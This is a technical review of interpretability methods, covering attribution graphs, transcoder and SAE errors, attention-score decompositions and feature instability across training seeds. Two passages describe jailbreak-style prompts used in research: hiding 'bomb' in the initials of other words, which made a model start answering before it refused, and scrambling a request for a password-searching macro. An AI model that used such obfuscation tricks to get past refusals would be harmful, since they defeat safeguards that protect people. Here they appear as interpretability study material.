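A researcher who only needs the new activations can simply run the layer again with the changed feature. This gives the exact answer and, in Li's tests, was often faster. The times below are in milliseconds and cover all the changes at one token position of the main Pythia-70M pair, including the time needed to calculate the slopes:

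| Number of changes | A100, run again | A100, margin | Apple M4, run again | Apple M4, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| 192 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 58.3 | 41.1 |
| 768 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 165.1 | 76.9 |

On the A100, a data-centre graphics processor, running the layer again was faster at every number of changes tested. On the M4, a laptop and desktop chip, the margin prediction was faster at 192 or more changes. The standard prediction took 10.2 milliseconds for 48 changes on the A100. Most of that time went into calculating the slopes, and selecting the features again added little. The break-even point could differ for a larger model or for a path through many layers.

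### Features that matter because they are off

A feature can also affect an answer by being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active when it declines to answer because it lacks information. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for familiar people, or for questions with known answers, suppress these features. When the suppression succeeds, the model can answer.

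The "can't answer" features are on by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Suppose one of them has a threshold of 1 and receives these contributions when a user asks which sport a person plays. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows the one found in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Source of the contribution | Michael Batkin (invented person) | Michael Jordan |
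|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar name | 1 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −3 |
| Pre-activation | 3 | −1 |
| Active? | Yes | No |

The contribution of −3 is part of the reason the model answers "Basketball" instead of apologizing. But a standard attribution graph for "Basketball" includes only active features, so it has no "can't answer" node to receive the −3. The graph could show how Jordan's name promotes "Basketball" without showing what kept the "can't answer" feature off. Removing the known-answer features would raise the pre-activation to 2 and switch the "can't answer" feature on, but a prediction that keeps the same features active would also miss this change.

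The same arithmetic works for inactive features, because a pre-activation is a sum of contributions whether or not it reaches the threshold. Researchers can therefore add an inactive feature to the graph and trace the arrows into it, but it is hard to know which of the millions of inactive features to add.

Similar problems arise in image models. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that standard interpretability tools are poorly suited to studying inhibition because ReLU outputs zero whether a feature is weakly or strongly inhibited, while its output does distinguish weak from strong excitation. They propose studying images that strongly excite and inhibit the same feature at once, and separating the parts of the image responsible for each.

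### Finding inactive features with paired prompts

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and weaker or off for Jordan, so they are candidates for suppressed features on the Jordan prompt. Tracing their inputs on that prompt then shows the negative contributions from the known-answer features.

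Changing the features in the original model mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced an uncertain answer. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. As in the acronym example, the changes also often had to be much larger than the features' normal activations.

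Comparing two prompts can also help explain why an expected response doesn't appear. In one test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before refusing. The graphs showed where its words came from, but not why the refusal features had not activated sooner. Comparing the prompt with a direct request revealed two refusal-related features that were only 30% and 10% as active on the spelled-out word as in the direct request. Strongly activating a feature for making a bomb at that point could make the model refuse immediately, which suggests that it had not yet combined the word with the request.

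However, two prompts can differ in many more features than the relevant ones. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, compares the Jordan and Batkin prompts in Gemma 2 2B and finds 4,697 features that are active only for Jordan. Removing all of them lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had a similar effect.

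The post also narrows the search to 106 features shared by three famous people and absent for unknown ones. Removing these lowered the probability by 1.8 percentage points. Removing random features lowered it by 7.0 points on average, but each random set had 535 features, so the comparison is uneven. The model also lacks the training that teaches an assistant to decline questions, and the post found no default refusal in it. These results therefore don't contradict the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they show why a list of features that differ between prompts needs a random control.

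Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding candidates without a second prompt by looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Li's margins could help because they measure how close each feature is to switching on. But under TopK, most removals switch on some feature, and many of those switches may hardly matter. In the verb test, the newly active features accounted for only 8% of the change in the model's preference.

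The search would also miss features that several others suppress at once. If a second known-answer feature contributed another −3 in the Jordan example, the pre-activation would be −4. Removing either known-answer feature would raise it only to −1, so the "can't answer" feature would stay off until a researcher removed both.

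## What do the features and the fixed attention patterns leave out?

Contributions can add up exactly and still leave much of a model's computation unexplained. Every sum includes the reconstruction error, a vector that no feature describes. The sums also use attention patterns copied from the original run, and nothing in the attribution shows how the model computed those patterns.

### How much the features miss

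The error terms keep the sums exact, but no arrows lead into them in an attribution graph. Researchers can calculate how much an error adds to a later feature, but they can't trace the error back to the prompt. The original model computed that part of the layer's output from the prompt, using MLP neurons that the graph doesn't include.

Published figures for the missing part use several measures:

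| Work | Year | Model | Measure | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 4,096 features | 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP's improvement in loss | 21% |
| The same, 131,072 features | 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP's improvement in loss | 5.5% |
| Marks and colleagues | 2024 | Pythia-70M | Variance | 1–15% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance | up to 35% |
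| Ameisen and colleagues | 2025 | 18-layer research model | Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% |
| The same | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Normalized reconstruction error | 21.7% |
| Draye and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Variance | 20–30% |

The first two rows correspond to the 79% and 94.5% of the loss improvement that the model kept. More features clearly helped in those two rows, but the table shows no trend over time because the models, layers and measures differ.

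These percentages also do not translate directly into shares of a contribution. In the earlier worked example, the error was only 2% as long as the layer's output but supplied 12% of a neuron's pre-activation.

### Running the model without the errors

Marks and colleagues tested how much the error terms mattered by removing them from their feature circuits for verb agreement. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M's performance, and even the largest circuits did not restore it. Removing the errors in the MLP and attention outputs did less damage.

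This is likely because an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct the sum of everything that earlier layers added. Dropping its error discards part of that whole sum, while dropping an MLP's error discards only part of what that one MLP adds. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a forum post with preliminary results, reports the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B.

An SAE's error can also harm a model's predictions more than a random error of the same length would. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites Gurnee's finding that, in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

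This seemed to suggest that SAEs miss something unusually important. But the gap disappeared when other researchers replaced the random step with one in the direction of the difference between two real activations. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step probably falls mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's output, which would make it a weak comparison. The SAE's error may be no more harmful than other changes of the same length along directions that the model uses.

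### Scoring a graph

The replacement and completeness scores introduced earlier measure more directly what the features explain. The replacement score traces influence all the way back to tokens or errors, while the completeness score counts only the inputs one step back from each node and gives influential nodes more weight.

Suppose a logit receives 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error, and the feature receives half its input from a token and half from another error. Only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence starts at the token, so the replacement score is 0.40. The completeness score is higher:

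(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

The input from the feature counts as explained in the logit's score, even though half of the feature's own input is not.

On the "telephone" prompt described earlier, the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37 mean that 39% of the influence started at errors with the cross-layer transcoder and 63% with the per-layer ones. These figures describe one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over a set of prompts. The change from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest methodological improvement, and adding features brought large but diminishing returns. (Marks and colleagues use "completeness" differently, for how much of the model's performance remains after they remove the circuit.)

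Later gains have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests transcoders that share a budget of active features among all layers instead of giving each layer a fixed quota. With 360 active features per token, sharing the budget raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008.

A high replacement score doesn't mean that the model would work with the features alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the score as a measure of reconstruction, alongside unexplained variance. They judge whether a replacement works as a whole by comparing its predictions with the original model's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes a related confusion about "dark matter", a common name for what the features miss. Some researchers use the term for unexplained variance and others for the influence that passes through error nodes, and the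 two can differ.

### Failures behind a good average

An average replacement score can hide prompts on which the features explain almost nothing. If nine prompts score 0.7 and the tenth scores 0.05, the average is still 0.635.

In one such prompt, described by Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked for an office macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled some of the letters and mixed capitals with lower case. The model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input. A poor reconstruction is to be expected here, because the text was unlike most of what the transcoder was trained on. The graphs may therefore work worst on unusual inputs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to investigate unusual behaviour.

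The forum post on SAE errors reports a similar problem with average faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes in Gemma 2 2B had an average faithfulness of 0.833 on 50,538 verb-agreement prompts. Faithfulness was extreme on some prompts because the formula divides by the difference between the full model's score and the score with every node set to its average, which can be small. If those scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and the circuit scores 1.5, its faithfulness is (1.5 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 10.

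The average fell to 0.526 across only the 16,433 prompts on which the model was confident of the right verb. This average described few of the prompts well, because the circuit worked on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

### What the error contains

If reconstruction errors were random noise, leaving them unexplained might not matter much. Engels and colleagues found that they are far from random. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation itself:

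e(x) ≈ Bx

On activations not used to fit the matrix, the prediction explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half overall. A separate linear prediction explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

An SAE that ignores one direction would produce this kind of error. If x is (3, 4) and the SAE rebuilds only the first entry, the error is (0, 4). The error is always the second entry of x, which a matrix can predict perfectly from x. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. But the prediction uses the whole activation, so it doesn't show which features are missing.

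The nonlinear part of the error, which no matrix can predict, seems to differ in kind from the linear part. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear part. The nonlinear part still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

As SAEs grew with the number of active features per token fixed, the nonlinear part of their error stayed about the same size in the middle layers studied. If this continues, adding features will reduce only the linear part. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. Choosing the feature activations with a more careful search reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Adding a linear prediction from the SAE outputs of earlier layers reduced it more.

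The forum post suggests one reason earlier layers might help. A model may build a feature over several layers, and the errors may contain the partial results. In a Gemma 2 2B circuit for verb agreement, a series of error nodes comes before a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. The post calls the idea speculative, and not all of its authors fully agree with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that structure spread across layers doesn't by itself force an SAE to make errors in one layer. An SAE could presumably learn a feature for a partial result if the result was common enough.

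Even when the reconstruction is perfect, labels leave out part of what the features represent. Ameisen and colleagues consider this gap another major source of error, since labels are usually much too coarse to predict exact activations.

### Attention shows where information came from

With the attention patterns fixed, an attribution can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. Sometimes the choice of where to attend is the most important step, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has arrows from features for "Sally" on the earlier token to features that promote "Sally" and to the logit. It shows that the model copied the name, but not how the model found it.

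Researchers had already explained this kind of copying well with earlier methods. In an induction circuit, one attention head records the previous token at each position, so the position of "Sally" carries the information that the previous word was "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a later head attends to the position with that information and copies its word, "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could be seen as a step backwards from those methods.

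The omission is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. In another test, a user asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The graph for the model's answer, "B", led back to the letter B beside the right answer. It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

A word that matters mainly through attention can also look unimportant. In the graph for the acronym NDAG, the word "National" had minimal influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected where heads attended.

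### Why an attention score belongs to pairs of features

Before softmax turns them into an attention pattern, a head computes a score for each pair of positions. The position doing the reading supplies a query and the position it may read from supplies a key. With residual streams r_q and r_k at the two positions, the score is

(r_q W_Q) · (r_k W_K) / √d_head

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and d_head is the number of dimensions it uses. This is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, while the value-output path, with its pattern fixed, depends on only one.

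Each stream is a sum of a bias, features and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) Mᵢⱼ + all terms that include a bias or an error

Mᵢⱼ = (dᵢ W_Q) · (dⱼ W_K) / √d_head

Here fᵢ(q) is the activation of feature i at the query position and fⱼ(k) is the activation of feature j at the key position. The weight Mᵢⱼ is fixed for a given head, apart from the normalization scales, which researchers again hold at their original values. The terms add up exactly to the score.

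Each contribution to the score therefore comes from a pair of features, one query feature and one key feature. Suppose the query feature has an activation of 2, the key feature has an activation of 3, and the weight between them is 1. Together they contribute 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Removing either feature removes all 6, so crediting each feature with the effect of removing it would give a total of 12. Multiplying each activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation leads to the same double count.

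The expansion also grows quickly. If each position has 100 active features, a bias and an error, one head has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms for a single pair of tokens.

### Following the name and the right answer

Kamath and colleagues applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer and calculated how much each attention head contributed to each arrow in the graph. For the heads that mattered, they listed the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score.

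At the first "Sally" in the example, features for first names interacted with features for titles on "Aunt", and one set of heads copied over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another set of heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by changing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they entered the attention scores of the chosen heads. Removing the features stopped the copying, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3–10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads take over when one stops attending. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

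Several pairs of query and key features can work in parallel. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query position interacted with features for the token after "Mary" at the key position. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. The two groups interacted little with one another, so a single list of important features would miss how they were paired.

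In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score came from these features paired with the query's constant bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. Query features for multiple-choice questions strengthened this tendency. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on B's tokens and adding them to another answer's tokens supported this account.

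Kamath and colleagues then wanted to know how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. They found inputs from features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but couldn't follow the calculation further because error nodes, which stand for what the features leave out, obscured the inputs from other tokens.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The method also revealed a mechanism that Kamath and colleagues had not expected. When asked to answer yes or no, the model says "Yes" to whether a banana is yellow and "No" to whether it is red. They found no clear evidence that it does this in the way one would naturally guess, by recalling a banana's colour and comparing it with the one in the question.

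Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not match. Yellow and banana features together raised the attention score in the first set of heads and lowered it in the second, while red and banana features had the opposite effects. Both sets received similar information from "banana", so an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns could not explain why the question about yellow led to "Yes" and the one about red led to "No".

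Suppressing a yellow feature and adding a red one at the query position changed where the heads attended and switched the answer to "No". Scaling up the output of even one head could also change the answer. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In these sums, features for numbers five apart interacted with features for 5 or 6.

### What the pairwise account costs

These explanations required a different kind of graph. With transcoders, it is hard to measure each head's contribution because many routes through attention heads connect distant layers. Using SAEs at every layer removes chains of heads across layers, so the attention part of each arrow is a sum of separate contributions from the heads in a single layer. But the arrows pass through the original MLPs, so they depend on neuron slopes and may hold only for the prompt studied.

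Kamath and colleagues tested two alternatives, training SAEs on the attention outputs and replacing attention layers with multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions. In their tests of both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

The pairwise formula also breaks down only the attention score, not the share of attention a token receives. Softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so the attention on one token depends on the scores of all the others. If "Sally" has a score of 4 and the only other position has a score of 2, "Sally" receives 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 4, "Sally" receives 50%, even though the contributions to its own score haven't changed. Researchers can inspect the scores at the other positions, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

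Position causes another difficulty. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so part of the attention score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers left open how the model would choose the most recent name if the text mentioned several aunts.

Work from 2026 has added tools for studying these scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides a head's query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces instead of listing thousands of pairs. These include subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe HeadVis, which displays a head's patterns alongside the features that contribute to its scores and outputs. They built it partly because a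 head can behave quite differently on varied text than on the examples chosen for a study.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

Transcoders made MLPs easier to trace, so several groups have tried to do the same for attention. A multitoken transcoder, described in an earlier update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives each feature its own attention pattern by mixing the patterns of the original heads. One feature can then capture work that the model spreads over several heads. But the transcoder still takes the original patterns as input, so it doesn't explain how they arose.

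Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces attention heads with smaller units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer. It obtains a clear graph of an induction circuit by alternating between ordinary attribution and tests of the query-key pairs. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

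The approach has since been applied to a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for this model with separate nodes for transcoder features and Lorsa units. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed the "complete replacement models" used for these graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. Replacing attention as well as the MLPs makes more of the computation visible but also adds a second source of reconstruction error.

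Another option is to retrain the model so that it attends to fewer tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed. The probability of an open gate is σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ squeezes the product of the query and key into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target τ:

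minimize Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), subject to loss ≤ τ

The results were striking for such a small loss in performance:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Each arrow in an attribution graph also had fewer heads behind it, which made the responsible heads easier to identify. The training texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so longer documents might need more connections.

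The main drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original. The retrained model's predictions stay close to the original's, but it may attend to a token for different reasons, just as a transcoder can match an MLP's output by a different mechanism. The open-source library CLT-Forge, which shares two authors with this work, still holds attention patterns fixed in its 2026 version. Its developers plan to address this with the sparse-attention method.

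## Would another set of features give a different answer?

Researchers assign contributions to the features of one SAE or transcoder. This set of learned features is called a dictionary. Another dictionary trained on the same layer could divide the same activity differently, and many dictionaries can rebuild the layer's activations about equally well. A feature's share of a logit on one sentence therefore depends partly on which dictionary the researchers trained.

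### One feature or two

Suppose three features supply a total of 10 to a ReLU neuron in the next layer. The neuron's bias is −6.2, so its output is 3.8. In a larger dictionary, two narrower features, A1 and A2, replace feature A:

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, largest first | A 4, B 3.5, C 2.5 | B 3.5, A1 3, C 2.5, A2 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |
| Total after pruning contributions below 2 | 10 | 9 |
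| Neuron's output without A, or without A1 | 0 | 0.8 |

B now ranks first, although nothing about B has changed. Pruning drops A2, which carried a quarter of A's contribution. Removing A switches the neuron off, but in the larger dictionary, removing any single feature leaves it on. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time could conclude that the neuron depends on A when using the smaller dictionary, and on no particular feature when using the larger one.

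The total stays at 10 because the neuron is part of the original model, and its input doesn't depend on the dictionary. In practice, the reconstruction error also differs between dictionaries, so the total that stays fixed is the sum of the contributions from the features, biases and error. A1 and A2 together still contribute 4, and removing both has the same effect as removing A.

### Splitting and absorption

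Feature splitting is the replacement of a general feature by several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues looked for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku using twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during". They found no general feature for saying "during", since each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Features tended to be less general in larger cross-layer transcoders.

The narrower features may still make sense, since the word can follow different kinds of context. But an attribution for one prompt could assign a large contribution to a feature that is inactive on the next prompt, even though the model predicts the same word. Twelve prompts for one word are too few to show how common this is. Smaller dictionaries may have broader features, but they capture less of the model's computation.

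In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role on certain inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a feature for that word activates instead.

Training for sparsity can produce such holes. Let the direction (1, 0) represent starting with L and (0, 1) represent lions, and suppose the activation vector at "lion" is (2, 3). One feature for each direction could rebuild the vector with activations of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. A single feature pointing towards (2, 3) could rebuild it with an activation of √13, or about 3.6, so it would use fewer active features and incur a smaller penalty.

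Now suppose the model has to name the word's first letter, and the logit for "L" equals the first entry of this vector:

| Dictionary | Contribution of the starts-with-L feature | Contribution of the "lion" feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| With absorption | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both attributions are exact. The model may use the same direction to spell "lion" as it does for "lamp" and every other word that starts with L, but the second attribution makes it look as if the model has a special way of spelling "lion". Labeling the feature "lion" would hide that it also carries the first letter.

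### Supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by combining related nodes into supernodes and treating each supernode as a single unit. In the earlier acronym example, the three features for "digital" formed one supernode because only the initial D mattered. On a prompt about computers, the differences between those features might matter.

The value of an arrow between two supernodes is a weighted average of the share of input that each node in the target group gets from the source group. Nodes that get more of their input from outside their own group get more weight. Suppose one target node gets 60% of its input from the source group and none from its own group, while another gets 10% from the source group and half from its own. The arrow's value is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5, or about 0.43.

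The researchers have to decide which nodes to group. Depending on the claim they want to test, they group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the logits, or have similar arrows. They generally want the nodes in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Their group for Michael Jordan even includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

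Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this process is somewhat subjective and probably loses information. Two researchers could group the features in the same graph differently and report different contributions. Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups changed answers about as reliably as groups labelled by a person, so some of this work may not need human judgement.

Grouping helps less with absorption. Adding the "lion" feature to a group for words that start with L would restore the missing 2, but it would also add everything else the feature represents.

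### Training the same dictionary twice

Two dictionaries can differ even when they have the same size and training data, because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features and the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

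Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, but longer training increased the overlap.

Absorption is probably not the main cause. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption tends to increase with longer training, so if it were responsible, longer training should reduce the overlap. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test may not work well on MLPs.

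These percentages count every feature equally. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also measured the importance of the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a close match in another run. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

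This average is not directly comparable with the 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues required a match only between decoder directions and studied a different model. Within their own tests, the type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
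| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU features were the most repeatable but left the most variance unexplained. More training made TopK SAE features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Individual unstable features had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large to roughly compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. A feature with a large contribution is therefore more likely than most to reappear in another run, but these results are averages, so this may not hold on a particular input.

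The unstable features also had something in common across runs. Individually they rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same low-dimensional part of the activation space each time. This can happen because many sets of directions describe the same space. Take the vector (3, 4) in a plane:

| Feature directions | Activations |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 5 and 0 |

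Both pairs of features rebuild the vector exactly. One pair divides it between two features and the other assigns it all to one, but the plane's total contribution is the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They note that instability can arise this way, but that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

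A convincing label is weak evidence that a feature would reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Many features still received high-scoring descriptions, but few reappeared with a different seed.

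### Moving a graph between seeds

If two dictionaries describe the same computation in different terms, researchers should be able to translate an attribution from one to the other. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tests this on TopK SAEs that Li trained from six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. The graph at one token position is a matrix of slopes from the features at layer 3 to the pre-activations at layer 4:

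W = E J D

D holds the decoder directions at layer 3, E holds the encoder directions at layer 4, and J holds the slopes of the model's own computation in between. J is the same for every dictionary. Suppose the directions of dictionary A are exact combinations of those of dictionary B. The decoder directions are then D_A = D_B M and the encoder directions are E_A = N E_B, where the matrices M and N hold the weights of the combinations. Putting both into the formula gives

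W_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M

so the two graphs contain the same information. Li looked for such combinations, using up to 32 directions from B for each direction in A. The score is the share of the squared norm of A's graph that the translated graph reproduces. (The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the slopes.)

| Part of A's graph to reproduce | Features used from B | Score |
|---|---|---|
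| Whole graph | All, matched one to one | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | All, in combinations | 0.57 |
| Active features | All, in combinations | 0.85 |
| Active features | Active only, in combinations | 0.47 |

One-to-one matching fails because only 20% of the decoder directions could be fitted closely enough with a single direction from the other seed. Combinations of directions work much better, and for every pair of seeds they also beat random combinations of the same number of directions. Much of the difference between seeds therefore seems to be in how the computation is divided up.

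The last two rows matter most for attribution graphs, which usually list only active features. Leaving out B's inactive features lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.47. Most of this loss comes from features just below the activity cutoff. When Li restored the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff, 73% of the loss disappeared, compared with 11% for a random tenth. A feature just above the cutoff in one dictionary may partly correspond to features just below it in the other, which an ordinary graph would leave out.

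The order of the training data also lowers the score. Two SAEs with the same starting weights that saw the data in different orders scored only slightly higher, at 0.51. These results cover one small model and one activation rule. The scores also compare slopes. A contribution is a slope times an activation, so the loss could be larger or smaller for contributions.

### What identifiability promises

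*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies when training reliably gives the same result. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs with unlimited data would produce almost the same decoder directions and feature activations, ignoring differences in the features' order or sign.

Two encoders can use the same feature directions and still activate different features on the same input. In the earlier worked example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) rebuilt the vector (5, 4) with activations of either 2, 0 and 5 or 5, 4 and 0. Both solutions use two active features, so limiting the number of active features to two doesn't rule out either one. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses all the features has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but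 activates different features on some of it.

A condition on the dictionary can rule this out. For a small number δ and any list z of feature activations with few nonzero entries, it requires

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

This means that the reconstruction Dz must be about as long as the list of activations z. The example breaks this condition because the difference between its two solutions, (−3, −4, 5), has a squared length of 50, but its reconstruction is zero. If the condition held for such differences, two different solutions could not give the same vector.

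Checking every combination of features is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations built from pairs of activation patterns that occur in the data. They prove that the activations are then nearly identifiable, provided the reconstruction is good and the features occur in varied enough combinations. They also report that SAEs modified based on these results are more stable than standard TopK SAEs.

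Such a guarantee would make contributions repeatable, but it wouldn't show that the features are the ones the model uses. Nelson and colleagues chose their definition because runs can be compared without knowing the true features, and they describe repeatability as a prerequisite for finding those features. Every run could still have the same error. For example, if sparsity always favours absorbing the letter L into "lion", all the dictionaries may give the same misleading attribution.

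Explanations can also be ambiguous at the level of whole circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Larger networks might be less ambiguous, but they have too many candidates to check this by listing them all.

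### Using neurons instead

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model. Researchers don't have to train a dictionary, so there is no seed to choose and no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the AI research organisation Transluce, argue that unfair tests led researchers to dismiss neurons too early.

They identify two problems with earlier comparisons. First, researchers had used the entries of the MLP's output as the baseline. The MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons by that point, so there is no particular reason for a single output entry to have a distinct role. Second, integrated gradients can be inaccurate in deep models.

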